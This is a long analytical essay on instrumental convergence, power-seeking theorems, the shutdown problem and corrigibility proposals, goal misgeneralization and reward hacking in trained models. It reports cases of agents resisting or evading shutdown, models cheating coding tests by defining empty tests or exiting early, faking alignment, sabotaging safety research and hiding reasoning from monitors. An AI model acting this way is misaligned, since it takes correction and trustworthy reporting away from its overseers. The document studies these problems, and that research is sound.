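The inequality applies to one robot with one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the wider claim. The paper examines whether the worry about power-seeking machines is merely anthropomorphism, citing LeCun, Zador, Pinker and Mitchell for that possibility.

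In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay for ever. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can reach any one of three end states. Each of the four end states gets a random reward from the same distribution, and the agent goes to the one with the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy takes the right branch three times in four. The agent has no preference for the right branch itself, but more of the end states it might want to reach are there.

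If the left end state is "switched off", avoiding it is best for three quarters of these random goals. With 99 end states on the right, the share would be 99 in 100. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as a larger example. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

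The general proof does not depend on a particular distribution of rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 5, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The largest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so most orders favour the right. Turner and colleagues prove that such a majority exists whenever one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another and the two sets do not overlap. Here, the three end states on the right contain a copy of the one on the left.

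They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

In the formula, s is the situation, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V\*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward for where it already is. If the rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction on the right has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

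The proof makes several demanding assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its rewards.
- In the version about shutdown, only the long-run average reward counts, so the agent is indifferent to what happens on the way.
- "Most" reward functions means most reorderings, with every reordering counted equally.

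Turner and colleagues acknowledge the main limitations of their results: many real tasks are only partly observable, trained systems rarely find the best policy, and designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random. They write that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. The theorem also treats reward functions as goals, since it assumes that the agent acts optimally for them. It does not address whether training would produce such an agent.

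Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, the most powerful position isn't always the best one to aim for. In another of the paper's small environments, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is the better choice for only a third of random reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, replaces the requirement that an agent follow the best possible policy with a much weaker one. Changing some setting, such as the agent's goal, must be able to redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, an agent at the fork might settle for any end state with a reward above 0.6, and pick at random if several or none qualify. It will often miss the best end state, but all four are still equally likely to be chosen, so it too goes right three times in four. An agent that always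 turned left, whatever its goal, would not meet the requirement.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier studied resources in a different model. Its universe consists of separate regions, and the agent cares about the final state of only some of them. More resources make more actions possible. Some activities eventually return all the resources they use, as solar panels return the energy used to make them, so they cannot leave the agent worse off. The agent therefore has a reason to exploit a region it doesn't care about. It will trade with others only while trade gets it more than force would. These conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumption that extra resources never do harm, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

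### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk. The fork example leaves out such drawbacks, because turning right takes no more effort than turning left and the agent has no preference about the route itself.

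Gallow considers an agent that could care about everything in its situation, including what it does along the way. He gives the agent random desires, with no outcome expected to satisfy it more than any other. In a single choice between two actions, such as disabling a switch or leaving it alone, these desires are equally likely to favour either. With n actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, so even the least promising of three has at least a 25 per cent chance.

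Three tendencies remain in Gallow's analysis. One is that an agent making a series of choices is more likely to choose whatever leaves it more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait on the first day four times in five. The calculation is the same as for the fork, and to that extent Gallow's analysis supports Turner and colleagues.

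An agent with random desires is also somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An action with one certain outcome is as good as that outcome, which could be the agent's favourite, while an action with ten possible outcomes is worth roughly their average, which is seldom extreme. As Gallow points out, this may count against self-improvement, whose results are hard to predict.

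The remaining tendency is for an agent to keep its desires as they are. Suppose the agent will soon choose between prizes a and b, but could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever prize it now prefers, but if it changes them, it gets a. Keeping them is best about two times in three, because it leads to the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one.

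*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in the journal Philosophical Studies, disputes this last point on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. That may be correct about what rationality requires, but a planner compares predicted results with the goal it has when it chooses. If it predicts that a new goal would lead to less chess, it will reject the change.

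Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, because he finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or technology. To show that a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival, he imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will usually prefer to play. The example proves his point, but only because the safe option ends the game, whereas outside such puzzles an agent usually loses its options when it is destroyed.

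The random desires also limit how far Gallow's results apply to real machines. They include as many desires to be off as to be on, but people seldom build a machine to have it switched off. Nearly every task that someone would give an AI system requires it, or a replacement, to keep working until the task is done. One can predict what a coffee robot will do by applying the inequality to a desire for coffee. The theorem of Turner and colleagues has the same weakness, since it also counts goals that nobody would choose. Omohundro's argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary tasks than for goals in general, although how much a machine would do to protect itself still depends on what it would lose by doing so.

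Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more moderate than Gallow. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, because one often can't say which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. Whether a laboratory or a fleet of ships gives an agent more power, for example, depends on whether it wants to make a vaccine or move grain. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since controlling both the laboratory and the ships would help with either goal.

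The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to using results like Turner's as evidence of existential risk. A newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), focuses on the step from "power would help" to "the agent will pursue power". Agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. To conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity, one must also show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would do it to gain power. In the inequality, c may exceed p × V even when p × V is large.

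### Why people sent for coffee behave differently

Mitchell points to the same gap when she objects that a person sent for coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources. Another of her examples in Quanta Magazine is the video generator Sora, which nobody expects to guard against a shutdown before it makes a video. She thinks people suspect chatbots of such things only because chatbots use language so well.

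Omohundro's defenders can explain both cases. A person fetching coffee does take small steps to avoid interruption, such as looking both ways before crossing the road, because being hit by a car would end the errand and looking takes almost no effort. The same person doesn't lock the office door to stop colleagues from calling them back, because an interruption is unlikely and not very important, while locking people out would damage friendships and might get them fired. With V = 10, p = 0.01 and c = 50, the inequality correctly predicts that the person will leave the door unlocked. The argument never applied to Sora, which generates videos and does not plan around being switched off.

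But this reply partly supports Mitchell's position. It implies that a machine with as many competing concerns as a person would behave about as moderately as a person, so a given goal leads to extreme conduct only if little else matters to the machine. Some people answer that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the machine's desires. His objection is only partly convincing, because greater ability does reduce the time and effort that an action takes. It wouldn't reduce a drawback such as harm to other people, if the machine cared about that.

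Both sides of this dispute use corporations as an example. Mitchell cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the single-minded machine in these stories really depicts a company that will do anything for its shareholders. Russell used companies as a real instance of the danger, arguing that fossil-fuel firms had pursued a fixed objective, profit, against everyone else's interests. If Russell is right about these firms, an agent made up of people with ordinary concerns can still pursue one goal too far when its structure leaves those concerns out of its decisions.

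### How a derived goal differs from a drive

LeCun and Zador's claim that machines lack a survival instinct is compatible with most of what Omohundro says. His chess robot has no such instinct either. It protects itself because it has a goal and believes that being shut down would interfere with that goal. Changing either the goal or the belief can remove the motive.

Suppose the coffee robot learns that if someone switches it off, a second robot will bring the coffee nine times in ten. A shutdown would then lose only a tenth of the task's value on average. With V = 10 and p = 0.2, preventing a shutdown is now worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, so the robot will no longer give up 1 unit of value to do it. Its goal has not changed, and the new belief would have the same effect if it were false. Evolved drives respond much less to beliefs. For example, someone standing on the glass floor of a tower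 may be certain that it will hold and still be terrified.

This makes a derived goal easier to remove than a drive, but sometimes also more effective. The human urge to breathe gives no warning in a tank of nitrogen. A planner that needed oxygen and knew what the tank contained would stay out, even if no machine like it had encountered nitrogen before. By the same reasoning, a planner can identify other unprecedented threats, such as a newly installed off switch.

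A derived goal also ends when it stops being useful. LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. That is true if the robot's goal was to bring one cup of coffee, but a robot whose goal was to keep the office supplied would still have a reason to stay on.

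## Would such goals outlast the task that gave rise to them?

A robot sent for one cup of coffee has a reason to avoid interruption for about five minutes. Its goal would become a lasting motive only if it applied in many situations, extended to outcomes beyond the current errand, and survived attempts to change it. These properties can occur separately. A chatbot's tendency to be polite applies in nearly every conversation but doesn't extend beyond the next reply. A program that monitors a nuclear waste store may have an objective that runs for a century, but that objective covers one job in one place, and an engineer can quickly rewrite it.

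### Boudry's case for temporary goals

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that designers can avoid building machines with lasting goals of this kind. Like LeCun and Zador, he traces the urge to survive to natural selection, which he thinks also made people resist attempts to override their goals. Exceptions, such as cult leaders talking followers into suicide, are rare. Until recently, every goal-directed agent people knew of had evolved, so they expect digital agents to have goals arranged in the same way.

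Boudry's counterexample is a chess program. In a loose sense, it has the goal of checkmating its opponent, but only within one game, or even one move. No chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. Future systems will have more complex aims, but Boudry sees no reason those aims should apply in every context, and he thinks pursuing one objective at the expense of everything else would be stupid by most standards. One can even imagine an intelligence that understands a great deal without striving for anything.

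Boudry therefore recommends that designers make goals conditional and limited in time. The system should pursue its objective "only while you are running" and always subject to further instructions. Designers might also set the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming. He would also discard Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. He concedes that unsupervised Darwinian competition among machines could produce a robust drive for self-preservation, but denies that intelligence or long-term objectives would do so by themselves.

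The chess example is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary engine, like Deep Blue, has no representation of an off switch. If an engine with the same goal could model the room and control the door lock, it would have a reason to keep the door locked until it delivered checkmate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal takes any time to achieve, an early shutdown sets it back by definition, whatever one thinks of instrumental convergence. A narrow goal does limit how long this reason lasts, since the engine would have no use for the lock after the game.

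The condition "only while you are running" also needs careful wording. Suppose a robot that makes ten cups of coffee an hour has the goal of making as many as possible while it runs. It would make 80 cups in eight hours but only 20 in two, and it can affect how long it runs, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown after two hours. To remove that reason, designers would need a goal that ranks eight-hour days against each other but never against a two-hour day.

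### How a goal could come to last

An agent whose goal already extends into the future has a reason to protect that goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strict version, in which an agent that cares only about maximising a certain score will never knowingly replace that score with another. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which would make it easier to reach deals with others.

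This argument assumes a goal that already concerns the future, so it explains why a lasting goal might be hard to remove, but not how the goal arose.

Training on long, difficult tasks is one possible source of such goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the site If Anyone Builds It, allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist through obstacles, if some simple drug turned out to work. But they think curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic system. They believe the push to solve such problems has already begun to make systems more driven. They cite OpenAI's model o1, whose determined behaviour in a computer-security test came from training on generic puzzles, not on hacking.

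A system can be persistent in a task without caring about it afterwards. A good locum doctor works hard for every patient on the ward and then moves to another hospital. Hard tasks most directly favour a general tendency to keep going at whatever the current task is. That tendency would be a drive, since it operates across many situations, but its goal would change with each assignment. The difference matters less in practice as tasks get longer, because a system that spent three years on ageing research would have a reason to stay in operation and keep its funding throughout.

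A goal can also persist outside the neural network. A language model's parameters don't change between conversations, so by default nothing carries over from one session to the next. Developers get round this by storing text, such as a standing instruction that an operator puts at the start of every session, or notes that an agent writes for later sessions to read. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers writes a note to keep some capacity in reserve, because a product launch is coming. Months after the launch, new sessions may still be acting on the note, even if no session lasts longer than an hour.

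Boudry observes that language models respond only when someone queries them, but a timer can query a model every minute. Such a goal is less worrying because anyone with access can delete the text that states it. It would become hard to remove only if the agent had both a reason and a way to stop them.

### Can designers simply forbid resistance?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system would tolerate being shut down or altered, would not deceive or manipulate its programmers, would tend to repair broken safety measures, and would preserve the programmers' control as it developed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later stated a narrower shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the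 pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A clause like Boudry's can fail even in a simple grid world. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. Without special precautions, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button so that no request arrives. If the designer rewards shutdown instead, the agent loops back to trigger extra requests. The designer could also penalise pressing the button, but outside a grid world nobody can list every way an agent might prevent a request.

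Thornley proved a more general version of this conflict, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Staying on is worth 10 to the agent, and being shut down is worth 6. Then preventing the press has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

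while leaving the button alone is worth 8 and trying to get it pressed is worth 6.4. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the order reverses, and the three options are worth 10.2, 11 and 11.8. Only when shutdown is worth exactly 10 does the agent have no reason to interfere. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

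Designers could try to keep the two values equal by compensating the agent for whatever a shutdown makes it lose. Arbital's *Utility indifference* treats this as part of a harder problem, because the agent should also want to keep the button working, even if it can modify itself. The original requirements included a tendency to repair the button, but an agent that is exactly indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it. In 2015 Soares and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the requirements.

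Several later proposals avoid the conflict by giving something up. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the requirement that the agent not cause a shutdown. They suggest making shutdown its final goal, so that an agent with access to its own off-button "will simply push it and be done". The goal acts as a tripwire, shutting the agent down if it escapes control, but an agent that can't reach the button has a reason to make people press it, perhaps by frightening them.

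Thornley's own proposal gives up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers 80 cups of coffee in eight hours to 70 in eight hours, but has no preference between 80 in eight hours and 20 in two. As Thorstad recounts, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this pattern in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. The researchers measured neutrality about length by

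neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that always extends the game scores 0, and one that extends it half the time scores 1, the maximum. The trained agents were close to the maximum, and collected nearly as many coins as was possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can give up much of what it could gain. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Hudson adds that the method doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as certain.

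Hudson's alternative is to let the agent refuse shutdown at no cost, so that it gains nothing from the detour, and then to change the rewards. Each action earns what it would have earned under the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Here are some invented values for the grid world, with a bonus of 0.1:

| Action | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
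| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The new goal makes the agent care only about its immediate reward, which includes a prediction of long-term results. Under this goal, the best action is the one the designer wanted. Hudson proves that under certain conditions the change does not reduce performance. The method also requires that blocking shutdown requests take at least a little effort. It worked in grid worlds, and a version written into prompts made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. But the proof assumes an agent that acts optimally on the new goal, and training may not produce one.

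A different approach relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop only a bad one, letting the owner decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent accepts shutdown because a request to stop is evidence that the plan is bad. Hudson points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to satisfy the owner, which is itself an unsolved problem, and that it can fail when the agent and the owner have only partial information.

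Thorstad thinks the shutdown problem is much less alarming than Thornley's theorem suggests, because people can ask an AI system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason to comply. Thornley argues that fully aligned agents would be hard to create, but Thorstad thinks an agent that occasionally disobeys is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

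This defends Boudry's position better than the clause about reward does. But the dog obeys because it cares about other things, such as its relationship with its owner. An AI system that cared about similar things would have little need for a clause against resistance, and one that didn't would have a reason to look for a way around the clause.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) question whether even a perfectly rational agent has to protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguishes means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro rely on means-rationality, but Southan, Ward and Semler object that it requires an agent to adopt suitable means only to goals it still has.

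In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day without pressing it. On the paper's account, she is never irrational, because on the first day she is painting and on the second she no longer wants the wall blue.

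The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press it to get one. The paper already includes an answer to this objection, which is that Marian never fails at a goal she has at the time of the failure. But the critic holds that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and that Marian has already neglected those before anything fails.

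Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference with two formulas. An agent could choose its actions to maximise either

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ scores it by the goal the agent has when it chooses, and Vₜ scores it by whatever goal the agent has at time t. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips or ten cakes a day for three days. If it makes paperclips on the first day and then switches its goal to cakes, the first formula gives 10 instead of 30, so the machine will keep its goal. The second formula gives 30 either way. But a machine that used the second formula would do better still by immediately adopting some goal that was trivially easy to satisfy, as the participant pointed out.

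Marian's critic is right about agents of the first kind, which include conventional planners, but rationality does not require a machine to be built that way. Southan replied that the paper denies only that instrumental rationality alone would make an AI preserve its goal. He thought AI systems might plausibly have preferences that preserve themselves for other reasons, such as being built to resemble humans. This supports Boudry to some extent, because designers who want a machine to accept new goals are not attempting something irrational. They still need a design that lets the machine accept new goals without rushing to adopt the easiest one available, and Hudson's is one candidate.

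### Goals an agent sets for itself

Any agent that plans also sets itself goals. An agent told to cut a building's energy use may decide to find out which floor uses the most, and therefore to get access to the meters. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* points out that there is no clear boundary between means and ends, though people usually assume that subgoals like these are purely instrumental. Someone can pursue a goal both for its own sake and as a means to something else, and people often pursue goals without having decided which they are. Environmental policy, for example, treats biodiversity as an end in itself, though a philosopher may ask what it is for.

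Dividing a goal into parts can also change what an agent does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that an agent can act rationally towards each of its goals separately without acting rationally towards all of them together. For instance, the nearest shop for bread and the nearest shop for milk may be at opposite ends of town, while a third shop slightly further away sells both. An agent that treated each purchase as a separate subgoal could miss the third shop, despite pursuing both subgoals sensibly.

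The same paper distinguishes goals from habits, which may not be rational. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. If they later learn that it doesn't help, they will stop, unless stretching has become a habit. Similarly, a planner that keeps working out its steps from its main goal will stop collecting meter readings once it no longer needs them. An agent that stored the step without the reason could go on collecting them, much as the server agent went on reserving capacity after the launch.

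Revising a final goal is harder to explain, because a planner with one fixed score has no other standard by which to judge that score inadequate. Heylighen objects that stories about instrumental convergence describe an agent with a single overriding goal, which is not how biological intelligence is organised. Language models learn from texts that express many different human goals and values.

An agent with several concerns can use some of them to revise others. Suppose a company tells its support agent to keep customer ratings high and to give accurate advice. The agent may discover that flattery raises ratings, decide that ratings are a poor measure of good service, and start trying to solve customers' problems even when the solution annoys them. The agent would have formed that goal itself, from concerns that its designers and its training had supplied. A vaguer instruction, such as "look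 after the customers", would leave the agent more to decide, because it would first have to settle what counts as looking after them.

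## Does training give a system the objective it was trained on?

Boudry's time limits and Hudson's altered rewards would help only if a system ended up with the goal its designers intended. Designers can write that goal into a planner, but they can only shape a neural network by choosing the objective it is trained on. The trained network may pursue that objective, pursue something else, or have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

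In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap, like Yudkowsky's screwdriver, has a purpose but doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a standard represented inside it. Gradient descent meets this definition, but a network that classifies images usually doesn't. Training could, however, produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below", and they call the standard it uses its mesa-objective.

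Programmers specify only the base objective, the standard that training uses to adjust the network. Any objective the trained network itself pursues, called a mesa-objective, may differ from it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success even though some people decide not to have children. They don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

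### How a reward changes a network

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that squares numbers, and the only test checks that the program returns 9 when given 3. The agent could pass the test by writing a program that squares any number or one that always returns 9.

The network gives each possible answer a probability, and a random draw decides which one the agent writes. The computer then runs the test, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the simplest version of a common method, called policy gradient, each parameter then changes as follows:

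new θ = θ + η × R × ∂ log p/∂θ

Here R is the reward, p is the probability the network assigned to the answer it wrote, and η again sets the step size. The last term is the rate at which the logarithm of p changes with the parameter, so a positive reward moves every parameter in the direction that makes the same answer more likely.

The behaviour that training strengthens depends partly on what the agent happens to try, as a toy network with one parameter, θ, shows. The agent takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 10 per cent. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than real ones, a single rewarded shortcut raises the probability to about 21 per cent, and a second raises it to about 37 per cent. If the agent had written the proper program first, the same reward would have lowered the probability of the shortcut to about 9 per cent.

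AI systems often learn reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in the reward at the expense of the intended goal. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could pass by defining its own empty test. After training, it did this with a wrong solution in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt. Adding a constraint to training suppressed the cheating without changing the task's reward, probably in part because the model tried it less often, so there were fewer examples for training to reinforce.

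In the formula, the reward only scales the change to the agent's parameters, and it doesn't depend on why the agent gave the answer. Agents that want to produce working software, pass the tests or get a high score can all write the same program and earn the same reward. An agent with no aim beyond the task can do so too, if it has simply learned to respond to similarly worded exercises with similar programs.

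They would behave differently in other circumstances:

| What training left behind | If a test contains a mistake | If nobody will score the program |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal: working software | Writes a correct program and fails the test | Writes a correct program |
| A proxy: passing tests | Writes a program that gives the mistaken answer | Has little to aim for unless it finds some tests |
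| Reward as a goal | Writes whatever it expects to score best | Has little reason to make an effort |
| A collection of habits | Does what similar exercises triggered in training | Writes the usual kind of program |

A real network could contain a mixture of these motives, with different ones active in different situations. Which one becomes strongest depends on the reward, but also on which patterns the network already contains and which are easiest for training to produce.

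### Is reward what the agent wants?

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorem about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally do not try to maximise reward, although people often assume that they want it. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, he thinks the premises needed to conclude that agents do maximise reward apply too narrowly to cover future, more powerful systems.

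Suppose a robot receives a reward each time it puts a bottle in a recycling bin. On his view, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which concern bottles and bins. Later, the robot learns that its trainer delivers the rewards by pressing a button. The robot could get more reward by pressing the button itself, but it has no history of acting for the sake of reward. If it has come to care about recycling, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since rewards for pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting bottles.

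The same forum post cites an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms are meant. The box-opening agent of Singh and colleagues kept an estimate of the future reward from each action and used it to choose what to do. That agent could reasonably be said to have reward as a goal, at least in a weak sense. A network trained with the formula above needs no such estimate to act.

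Turner's argument is also more convincing for a network that starts with random parameters than for a language model. The network with random parameters has no concept of reward when training begins, so training can't strengthen plans to obtain it. The language model already has the concept because it has learned from text about rewards, graders and tests. If it sometimes reasons about how an answer will score, and then scores well, training will strengthen that reasoning too.

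### Agents that ran past the coin

Hubinger and colleagues used an imaginary maze to explain how an agent could learn a proxy. If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors is also rewarded for reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in trained agents. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right end, beside a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which varied enough that memorising a sequence of moves would not work.

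Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Their formal definition requires that the reward be low and that a system pursuing a goal be more likely to take the agent's path than a device that follows fixed responses.

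An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. This small difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score isn't clear evidence of partial success.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But designers can vary training this way only if they have thought of the proxy and can build situations in which pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal.

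It is also hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. In training, running right had always meant running to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to separate the two. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the training method also used a second output, called the critic, to estimate future reward, and the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. A coin's presence made no significant difference to those values. So the same training produced different proxies in the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward.

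In another experiment, an agent in a maze was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A planner would have stopped looking for keys once it had enough. Training made the agent seek keys even when it didn't need more to open the chests, which is closer to a drive than the derived goals of Omohundro's chess robot are.

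These experiments don't show that the agents searched through plans, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agents' tendency to run right could be a set of responses to what is on the screen. They run right persistently and competently within one video game, but that is far from having a motive that could operate in the wider world.

### What a language model learns before any reward

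The CoinRun agents started training with no knowledge, whereas a language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. Much of that writing is about people who want things.

If a story says that a woman has walked all day without eating, the next sentences are likely to involve food. To predict them well, a model has to capture something about what hunger leads people to do, and the same is true of jealousy, ambition and fear of death. The model can then continue a text as a person with those motives would, though this doesn't make it hungry or afraid. In a story, the result is a character, but if developers connect the model's output to an e-mail account or a command line, the same patterns can affect what the system does.

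Training can therefore strengthen a motive that was already there. It can also strengthen more than the designers intended, because human motives and traits tend to occur together in text. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to lie about other things. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One interpretation is that training made the model behave like the sort of character who would write such code.

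A model also learns from text how people talk about their motives, so its own account of what it wants is weak evidence by itself. In a more careful approach, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation before and after each task, then compared the ratings with the models' effort, performance and choices between tasks.

### When cheating on tests spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that reward hacking could have similarly broad effects. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat also faked good behaviour, sabotaged research on AI safety and reasoned about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study.

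The Anthropic researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a system prompt during training that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour did not spread. This matters for the comparison with drives because both groups of models earned reward by cheating, but what else they learned depended on the context.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose parameters are public. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The prompt contained hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

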